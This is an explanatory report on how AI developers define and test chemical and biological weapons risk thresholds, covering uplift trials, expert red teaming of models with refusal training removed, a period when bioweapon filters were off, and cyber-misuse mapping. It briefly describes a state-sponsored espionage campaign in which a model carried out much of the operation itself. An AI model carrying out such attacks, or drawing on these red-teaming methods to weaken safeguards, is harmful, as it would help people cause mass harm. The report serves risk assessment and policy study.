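| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: replaces the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons | Best AI models of 2023 (for CB-2) |
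| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | Significantly assists an actor with few resources, which substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties | None listed | None in the definition |
| Meta, May 2025 | Small groups with low or moderate skills succeed at complex work | Also considers highly skilled actors | Tools available at the time |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic's newer labels, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons.

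The labels are hard to compare across companies. At Microsoft, which the Forum also surveyed, the highest level, "critical", included models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled actor making a known weapon. OpenAI uses "Critical" only for novel threats or for a model that does all the work itself. A model that helped untrained people make a known weapon could therefore be "critical" at Microsoft and one level lower at OpenAI. Readers need to know whose definition applies to interpret a news report that a model "reached High" or "did not reach Critical".

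### What changed between CBRN-4 and CB-2

Anthropic's older threshold for sophisticated actors, CBRN-4, listed designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes and dramatically lowering technical barriers as examples of help that would count. The newer CB-2 threshold focuses on whether a model can replace a rare specialist. A model that halved the time a state programme needed, but didn't replace the programme's own leading scientists, would have been a strong candidate for CBRN-4 but would probably not meet CB-2.

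This difference mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". On a plain reading, that comes close to what CBRN-4 described. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path.

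Anthropic's newer definition narrows the kind of help that counts but lowers the severity that a novel weapon must reach. The February risk report described novel weapons that could cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas the current policy also includes those that could cause comparable damage.

There is a good argument for the narrower test of whether a model can replace a particular kind of specialist, because it is clearer. "Substantial uplift" to a team of experts is very hard to define, since almost any useful software speeds up their work, and a threshold that a good literature search tool could cross would not help anyone decide what to do. The risk with the narrower test is that the answer stays "no" for a long time while the same model makes existing specialists much more productive, which would help a programme that already has such a specialist and doesn't need a replacement.

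### How much help is "significant"?

Almost every definition in the table includes a word such as "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" without quantifying it. The Forum acknowledged in 2025 that developers have to use their own judgement, which makes thresholds difficult to compare between companies.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices made a serious attempt with a model's help, the first reading would mean one success and the second 10,000. OpenAI presumably means something in between, but a tester who recruits 50 volunteers needs to know what success rate would count. A trial that small could also easily miss an effect that matters. If the model enabled one novice in a hundred, there would be a 61% chance that none of the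 50 succeeded (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

Anthropic has set numerical thresholds for some individual tests. In one trial, participants wrote plans either with a Claude model or with the internet alone, and the company set the threshold at Claude-assisted plans scoring 2.8 times as high as the others. This gives testers a definite result to look for, but the score measures only written plans. A score 2.8 times as high does not mean an attack is 2.8 times as likely, so someone still has to judge how the scores relate to the likelihood of an attack.

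The CB-2 judgement is even less mechanical. Outside reviewers, in MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of Anthropic's case depended on exercises in which people judged the model's scientific reasoning and advice. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that the company had not made clear what higher result would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because if a company names the decisive result only after seeing the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold has moved, and the company may find it easy to explain away each small increase.

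Some of this pressure comes from having only two levels. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both kinds of weapon with Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. The post proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. The new levels would record decisions that companies already make between the two thresholds. But they would also add more thresholds that depend on words like "significant", so they would help only if each were tied to a test result fixed in advance.

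### From threshold to safeguards

OpenAI has promised that a model that reaches its High threshold will have security controls during development and strong safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not done when it published the framework. Critical no longer looks remote, because in 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in another category, cyberattacks.

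Anthropic makes no comparable promise to stop at CB-2. For models that reach CB-1, it plans to maintain classifiers, security against theft, vetted exemptions for trusted users and continual testing by people who try to break the safeguards. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying pathways and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

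Anthropic separately recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. At CB-2, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get reliable help from the model or steal it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

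This argument has some merit, since a user refused by one company may go to another, as happened after Anthropic banned the scientists behind the virus-enhancement proposal. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. If they all do, none of them will stop, and the thresholds will only determine what each company does while it continues development. Anthropic has promised that if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will require stronger evidence of safety and delay development if necessary.

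### Judging the risk that remains

The final step is to estimate how much risk remains after safeguards. Anthropic estimates both the marginal risk, which is what its models add to the risk already posed by other companies' models, and the absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose five companies offer equally helpful models with equally weak safeguards. Withdrawing any one model would change little, so the marginal risk of each is close to zero, but the absolute risk may still be high.

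In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" by both measures. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It based the second rating mainly on the limited abilities of its models at the time. It also reasoned that a catastrophe would require a well-resourced group to attempt such a weapon, succeed, and then release it, deliberately or by accident. The company considered each event plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It published no probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million a year.

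OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm and leaves a safety margin. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. This last requirement is useful because the company must state its assumptions early enough to monitor them. The framework gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk.

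Any such judgement also assumes that the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and revised its February judgement of the remaining risk. The February analysis had considered how attackers might evade the classifiers or steal the model, but the actual failure was a more ordinary gap in coverage that had already existed for months when the company published its rating.

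The people who run the business also make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

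### Methods from outside the companies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a more general procedure in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). In the second draft, voluntary guidance from January 2025, NIST asks developers, before they build a model, to describe who might misuse it and how, and to estimate its abilities from those of comparable models. They should then plan how to manage the risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and release the model only once they have adequately dealt with the risk. After release, they should look for actual misuse and report publicly on what they do.

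The most valuable part of this advice is to start early, because a company that writes its threat model after seeing the test results can, even unintentionally, choose the actor and baseline that make its AI model look safe. NIST also puts more weight than the company frameworks on what happens after release, when evidence about real users first becomes available. But the draft leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer.

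Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) worked in much finer detail in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*. They wanted test questions that cover an attacker's whole effort, because many existing tests concentrate on laboratory science. They divided that effort into broad categories, the categories into elements and the elements into tasks, then wrote the questions that an attacker might need to answer for each task. The structure includes operational work, such as planning, as well as technical work, and it allows for actors with different levels of ability.

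This design makes it easy to spot gaps by sorting test questions by task, such as when a company has 300 questions about one category and none about another. A developer can also look at the results at several levels and see, for example, that a model helps with one element but not with the category as a whole. It makes sense to consider the actor when interpreting an answer, because the answer to a question that is trivial for a specialist can be decisive for a novice.

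The first version covers only bacterial threats. The method also depends on the experts who draw up the tasks. If none of them thinks of a task, the test will have no questions about it, and the results will not reveal the omission. The structure also suits known weapons, whose stages experts can describe, better than novel ones.

### Were the threat models speculative?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2025) argued that judging whether an AI model increases biological risk requires both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it, and that the field had neither in a mature form. They examined two threat models, one in which language models give attackers information and help them plan, and another in which specialised biological tools help attackers create something new. They found the research on both to be at an early stage, often speculative,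 and limited in its methods and openness. They concluded that the AI models then available posed no immediate risk. Several of them worked at Cohere, which builds language models and so had an interest in the answer, but others were academics, and the criticism can be checked against the studies it covers.

Their main point about the first threat model was that access to information is only one part of an attack. The controlled studies available to them had found no statistically significant advantage for people who used a language model over people who used the internet alone. Those studies also measured only written plans, so even a positive result would not have shown whether anyone could carry the plans out.

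Later work answers part of this. Researchers have since run trials in which participants do physical laboratory work rather than only write about it. Developers now publish at least some of the assumptions about severity, actors and baselines behind their frameworks, so critics can identify particular weaknesses, as they did with the share of novices that OpenAI's threshold would require. Anthropic's five cases from September 2026 provide some evidence about who uses a model for worrying research, but they don't show that any of those people were building a weapon. The conclusion about immediate risk is also dated, because it concerned much weaker models. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

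Most of the criticism still applies to novel weapons. Anthropic itself called this threat model inherently uncertain and said it was difficult to connect to tests of what a model can do. The revised threshold assumes that scarce expertise now prevents such weapons. Many specialists may share that view, and it fits the failure of Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and graduates but lacked the right experience. But Aum was trying to use known agents, and no public case shows what would stop a well-funded team from making a new one.

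## How do developers test a model against the threat model?

Developers test parts of the threat model separately because they cannot let people attempt an attack to see whether a model helps them. They measure the model's knowledge of biology, ask specialists to assess its advice, and study whether people write better plans with it and whether novices get further in laboratory work with it. Much of the disagreement over AI and biological weapons is about how far evidence on one of these parts can substitute for evidence on the others.

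### What each kind of test measures

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | How often the model answers specialist questions correctly | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Expert red teaming | How useful and workable specialists judge the model's help to be | Whether less skilled users would get the same help |
| Planning trial | Whether people write better plans with the model than without it | Whether anyone could carry out the plans |
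| Tabletop exercise | Whether a small team with the model can match specialists on a research problem | Laboratory work, and projects that last for months |
| Laboratory trial | Whether people succeed more often at harmless stand-in procedures | Everything outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and keeping the work secret |

Benchmarks take the least effort of these methods, because once the questions exist a developer can run them on every new model. Human experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. But benchmarks don't involve a user, so these scores don't show what a person would do with the model's answers.

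Developers can run planning and laboratory tests as uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Red teaming and tabletop exercises usually have no comparison group, so the participants or graders estimate how the work would have gone without the model, and people may be poor judges of that.

No test in the table measures how many people would make an attempt, or how much harm a successful one would do. Those are two of the three terms in the harm formula, so a developer could not estimate risk from these tests alone, even if they were perfect.

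### Written plans

In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Graders scored the accuracy of their written answers out of ten. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either could plausibly be due to chance.

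This was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because each comparison had only about 25 people per group. If scores typically varied by two points from person to person (an assumed figure), the study could only have detected a gain of more than about 1.1 points. A real effect as large as the one OpenAI measured among the biologists would usually have gone undetected.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, also found no significant effect. Their study for the research organisation RAND compared the plans of 36 people, some with one of two language models and some with the internet alone. Plans were slightly worse with one model and slightly better with the other. Participants used the public versions, which often refused to help, so the results partly reflect the safeguards of the time.

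Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. A more recent example is Anthropic's 2025 planning trial for Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it assessed, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

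The control group averaged 25% of the available marks and the Opus 4 group 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set its threshold for this trial at 2.8 times. With groups this small, the gap between 2.5 and 2.8 means very little, because the ratio would have passed the threshold if one of the nine control participants had scored 25 points lower. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists this trial, alongside expert red teaming and several automated tests, among the evidence behind the decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

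Later trials recruited trained biologists. With Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as similar people with the internet alone. A 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, had 33 participants with doctorates. Those with a Claude model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those without, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged that even the best plans were not fully workable.

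The ratio in the Mythos Preview trial was about 1.7, lower than for Opus 4, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. The falling ratios are not good evidence that uplift is falling, because the tasks differed and trained biologists do better without help than novices do, which leaves less room for a large multiple.

Novices gained most when the task was answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without specialist training eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models working alone did better still, so on balance the novices made the models' answers worse.

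### Laboratory work

Two published trials have gone further and put novices in a laboratory with harmless materials. The smaller is the Los Alamos National Laboratory study that distinguished better answers on paper from "real uplift" at the bench. Its ten participants attempted a standard procedure with or without a language model. The researchers saw some sign of a benefit, but ten people are too few to establish one. The study is more useful for showing that researchers can measure bench skill safely than for its result.

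Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned them to work with language models or with the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but together resembled a longer and more demanding workflow. The researchers preregistered the trial by publishing their analysis plan before they had results, so they could not pick a favourable measure afterwards.

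Only four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. On individual tasks, the group with language models tended to do better. The largest difference was on one basic technique, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish.

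The trial found that language models did not significantly help novices, but this does not show that the models gave no help. The range of effects consistent with the results runs from a reduction of a quarter to a gain of more than two and a half times. Even a modest gain on each task could matter a great deal over a long effort, because the gains multiply from stage to stage. The trial also found no increase in overall completion, but with four successes in one group and five in the other, it could hardly have detected one.

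No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists in the laboratory. This is a serious gap, because they are the people most likely to be able to use the help.

### Why did the written and laboratory results diverge?

A novice with a language model can be several times as accurate on a written test as one without, yet hardly more successful in the laboratory. The simplest explanation is that the model can write the test answers itself, so the novice can score well by copying them without understanding anything. Tacit knowledge matters in the laboratory, where the same person has to handle the equipment, notice that something looks wrong and decide what to do next.

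Novices also have trouble using the model well. In both laboratory trials, wrong answers from the models sometimes held participants back, and participants often lacked the experience to recognise the errors or to ask a useful follow-up question. Models seem to help people more when they already know enough to question the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists gained more from GPT-4 than the students did. The difference was not statistically reliable, but it fits later reports from red teaming.

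Marking schemes widen the gap between a written plan's score and its chance of success. A grader may give 90% to a plan with nine good steps out of ten, but the plan cannot work if the bad step is fatal. In an early 2025 trial, Anthropic found that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Scores therefore rise smoothly as models improve, while the chance of success may stay close to zero for a long time and then rise quickly once the last serious mistakes disappear.

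Language models can help trained laboratory staff. In *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), OpenAI reported that a model had improved an established, harmless procedure when trained staff carried out its suggestions. The laboratory trials with novices may therefore have measured the novices' limits more than the models'.

The 153 novices worked with models from mid-2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Later models make fewer mistakes and may be better at guiding a beginner, but nobody has published a repeat of the trial with a Mythos-class model. Anyone who cites the trial in December 2026 as evidence about current models has to assume that a year and a half of progress made little difference to how much models help novices in the lab.

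### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it concluded that the model met CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 in September. The documents for Mythos 5.1 describe the evidence more fully.

Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it treats its strongest models as having passed, as a precaution. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. It also scored far above the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. It fell short on a DNA design test, where it satisfied all the criteria for only 1 of 10 targets. Even the lower of that test's two levels of concern requires all 10. Anthropic intends to retire the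 test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work.

Little depended on settling the question, because the safeguards for CB-1 were already in place. The company had more to decide about CB-2.

The results of the automated tests for CB-2 were no longer reassuring. Anthropic had worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on two computer tasks that use unpublished data, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. In the first, the model analyses a set of biological sequences and designs better ones. Since 2018, Dyno had given this task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Over eight attempts, Mythos 5.1's average beat three quarters of the human participants on design and nine tenths of them on prediction, and one attempt at prediction beat every human. In the second task, the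 model makes predictions about harmless viral shells used in gene therapy. Mythos 5.1, reasoning without special tools, outperformed a simple use of a dedicated protein model.

Anthropic also ran a version of the design task in which each model could study eight earlier attempts and their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, while earlier models had improved on all but one. This ability matters for the threat model because research on something new is largely a process of learning from failed attempts.

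Anthropic considers passing such tests necessary but not sufficient for crossing CB-2, so it based its decision on exercises with people. In expert red teaming, specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence developed scenarios with the model. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). No expert had yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0.

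The experts considered most of the resulting scenarios feasible, but gave their lowest ratings to the model's contribution. That contribution is what matters for a threshold about replacing experts, though the feasibility scores alone would have looked more alarming. Anthropic's own science fellows, who had not taken part before, produced plans that graders considered only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had to draw on their own expertise to get useful answers.

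A tabletop exercise tested more directly whether a model could replace expertise. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

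Of all the evidence, this exercise fits least well with the decision on CB-2. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But CB-2 concerns specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, while the exercise compared generalists with ordinary specialists. It also stopped at a written plan, and five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

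Anthropic decided against CB-2 because of four weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new, and it showed poor strategic judgement, for example by accepting a weak question as the user framed it. Anthropic had already considered these two weaknesses disqualifying in Mythos 5. Red teaming of Mythos 5.1 also found that the model sometimes misrepresented the findings of published papers and was badly calibrated on technical detail, giving guesses as if they were firm figures. Better tools and instructions reduced these problems somewhat, but the model still rarely produced new ideas. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others tended to carry them into later work.

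Anthropic had called the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and the Mythos 5.1 results show why. A developer can be confident that a model is safe when it fails a test of basic ability. Once the model passes those tests, the case for safety depends on experts' impressions of its judgement and originality, which are harder to measure. Anthropic also acknowledges that an exercise lasting a few hours might not detect a general improvement that makes all biological research more productive.

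The experts used a version of Mythos 5.1 without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide its abilities. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses were more pronounced in this version than in the finished model. It observed similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its conclusion, but says that the difference modestly reduced its confidence.

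The outside reviewers at MCNAIR agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Most of the case depended on human exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three rated the model's help with chemistry. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. They also thought Anthropic might have underestimated the model on the sequence design task, because the human participants had, by the reviewers' estimate, two to ten times the resources. Each person had up to three hours, at wages of perhaps $150 to $250 an hour, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (word fragments), worth about $50.

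Their complaint about resources is reasonable, since models often do better when they can work for longer. But more computing would probably have had little effect on the decision, because Mythos 5.1 had already passed the level Anthropic set for that test. The small number of experts is a more serious weakness.

### The position at the end of 2026

Anthropic has since tested two more models of similar strength. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, again treats the model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic made the same decision for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

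The exercises for Mythos 5.2 were larger. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, 16 people took part in each of two scenarios, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours (two working days) without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

But no submission, for this or any earlier model, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the time saved went into plans that graders thought had serious problems. A team of specialists wrote the highest-rated report, and the model still tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. The evidence is consistent with a model that makes capable people much faster without replacing the best of them, which does not count toward CB-2. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give warning before a model crosses the threshold.

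### How much can be inferred from the results?

Drawing a judgement about risk from any of the results so far requires several assumptions. The most obvious difficulty is small samples. If one in five qualified experts would give a model the top rating, a panel of nine would still have about a 13% chance of including none of them. The absence of a top rating is therefore some evidence that a model falls short of a world-leading expert, but a company should not put much weight on it without a larger panel. The three chemists' ratings ranged from the bottom of the scale to the second-highest, which shows how much the result can depend on who takes part.

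Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out what a model can do, mostly makes models look safer than they are. Examples include refusals in the RAND study, novices doing worse than the model alone, and limited computing time in the design task. A determined user with months to practise might overcome some of these problems. Anthropic thinks that getting the most scientific help out of a model remains difficult even for experienced researchers. This is partly reassuring, but a new tool or a more intuitive model could make it easier without any gain in the underlying knowledge.

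A test no longer helps developers compare new models once they all pass it. Small differences between top scores are also unreliable. On Anthropic's old version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, but after Anthropic updated the test, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

The control group's score limits how high an uplift ratio can go. In the Mythos Preview trial, people without a model earned 37% of the available marks, so even perfect plans would have scored only 2.7 times as high. The threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic used for Opus 4 would have been impossible to reach. Anthropic did not apply that threshold to the Mythos Preview trial, which had different participants. But a developer cannot carry a threshold from one trial to another without checking how well the control group does.

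Trial results are also uncertain because the participants differ from real attackers. Volunteers have a few days or weeks, and they lose nothing if they fail. A motivated actor might persist for a year, find help elsewhere and learn from mistakes. On the other hand, volunteers get a working laboratory, safe materials and supervision, and do not have to hide what they are doing. A trial could therefore understate or overstate the risk, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

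When results are this uncertain, the decision to require safeguards depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the plausible effect of a language model ranged from 0.74 to 2.62 times the normal chance of success. That range includes 1, which means no effect, so a rule that requires safeguards only if the models are proven dangerous would support release without them. The range also includes 2, so a rule that requires safeguards unless developers can rule out a doubling of a novice's chances would require them.

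Anthropic applied the stricter rule to Opus 4 in 2025, adding safeguards because it could not exclude the danger. It still applies that rule to CB-1. For CB-2, it has instead concluded that its models fall short of the threshold, though it admits the evidence is less clear than before. gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measurement creates a bias towards finding that a threshold has not been crossed. That bias is a real danger when a company needs strong evidence to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold but only a list of weaknesses to conclude that it has not, since reviewers can find weaknesses in almost any model.

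According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in the Mythos Preview system card, the version of the company's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, which suits the state of the evidence.

Anthropic has hedged by extending the wider safeguards it introduced with Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Wrongly concluding that a model is below the threshold would therefore do less damage than if the safeguards depended on that conclusion alone. The mistake would still matter for users whom the company exempts from those safeguards, and for anyone who gets around them.

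## What do biologists add to the work of security engineers?

Anthropic's case that its models fall short of CB-2 depends heavily on the opinions of a few biologists and chemists, which security engineers could not have supplied. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), most experts at breaking a model's safeguards cannot judge how harmful an answer about biology is, and most biologists have little experience of breaking safeguards. OpenAI works with both groups and pairs them for its most sophisticated tests.

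### What security engineers bring

Security engineers expect an opponent to study the defences, look for the weakest one and try something else after a failure. Most biologists work on problems that nobody has deliberately disguised, so their training rarely teaches them to think this way. Engineers also bring routines for monitoring, such as searching logs for signs of misuse, and for deciding who does what after a breach.

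Security engineers also share a vocabulary. MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of the methods computer attackers use, gives each known technique a number and groups the techniques by purpose, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Analysts at a bank and at an AI company can use it to compare attacks without first agreeing on terms.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, applied the database to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 purposes in the database. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

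The number of techniques an attacker used was a weak sign of skill in the data behind Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), though security teams have often relied on it. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the count accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. One state-sponsored espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because the model carried out much of the operation by itself, a behavior for which ATT&CK has no entry.

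The 832 accounts belong to people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so they are not a random sample. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They still had enough evidence to find that a familiar warning sign was nearly useless.

### Where biology differs

Nobody could do a comparable study of biological attacks, because the public record contains only a handful of attempts over several decades, and Anthropic could not establish intent in any of the five cases it published in September 2026. The nearest biological counterpart to ATT&CK is probably the hierarchy of tasks behind the test questions that Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. ATT&CK catalogues what attackers have done, whereas this hierarchy records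 what experts think an attacker would have to do. If one of the experts' assumptions is as poor as the one about counting techniques, they may not have the data to discover it.

Feedback is also slower in biology than in cybersecurity. Cyber testers can build a copy of a target and let the model attack it. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes work with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 computers, in which models with specially built tools reproduced an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data. The testers could see whether the attack worked and repeat it. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and it measured only harmless stand-ins.

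A software company can often release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but no one can do the same for the human body. The fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, and producing and distributing them took much longer. Defenders in biology therefore have more reason to find a weakness before anyone uses it, though they have less experience to guide their search.

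Tessa Alexanian, of the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, pointed out in a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast that a biological design can do no harm until someone physically produces it. Defenders can put safeguards at that step, an advantage with no clear equivalent in cyber security.

Engineers' methods of scoring risk need care when applied to biology. The traditional formula in cyber security multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues instead add up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so a case with no visible bad intent can still get a high score. This helps in deciding which accounts to examine first. In biology, however, the method would probably flag many ordinary virologists, because their work combines skill with dangerous material. Someone who understands the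 work would have to review those cases.

### Finding the bottleneck

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early approach to bringing biologists into this work. Over six months, leading biosecurity experts and Anthropic staff spent more than 150 hours testing an AI model through a secure interface without the usual monitoring and enforcement. They first defined the threat model by asking which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and reliable the AI model would have to be.

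Reliability matters because an attacker would usually need many correct pieces of information, so one alarming answer proves little. If a project depended on ten answers and the model got each one right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of getting all ten right would be only about 35%. At 99% accuracy per answer, that chance would rise to about 90%. A small improvement in a test score could therefore matter a lot, but only if the test covers the questions the project depends on. Engineers can do this calculation, but they need biologists to identify those questions.

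The experts found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, rarely in most of the areas they examined but more often in others. Anthropic concluded that the help to a bad actor was probably small but growing, and might become a real danger within two to three years. Twenty-two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution. This fits the forecast but does not confirm it independently, because Anthropic made both judgements.

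The engineers made the work repeatable. A company cannot easily spend 150 hours of scarce experts' time on every version of a model, so Anthropic turned part of what the experts knew into automated tests. It also found that automated filters and changes in training reduced the harmful answers.

Today's thresholds still depend on hard-to-check judgements about bottlenecks. Anthropic treats rare expert talent as the limiting factor for novel weapons, and OpenAI acknowledges that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would develop a weapon. If biologists have picked the wrong bottleneck, engineers may build a well-designed test that measures something of little importance.

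### Telling a workable answer from a plausible one

A model's wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones. In the trial with 153 novices, Hong and colleagues found that those with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those with the internet alone, but the two groups asked for the correct materials about equally often.

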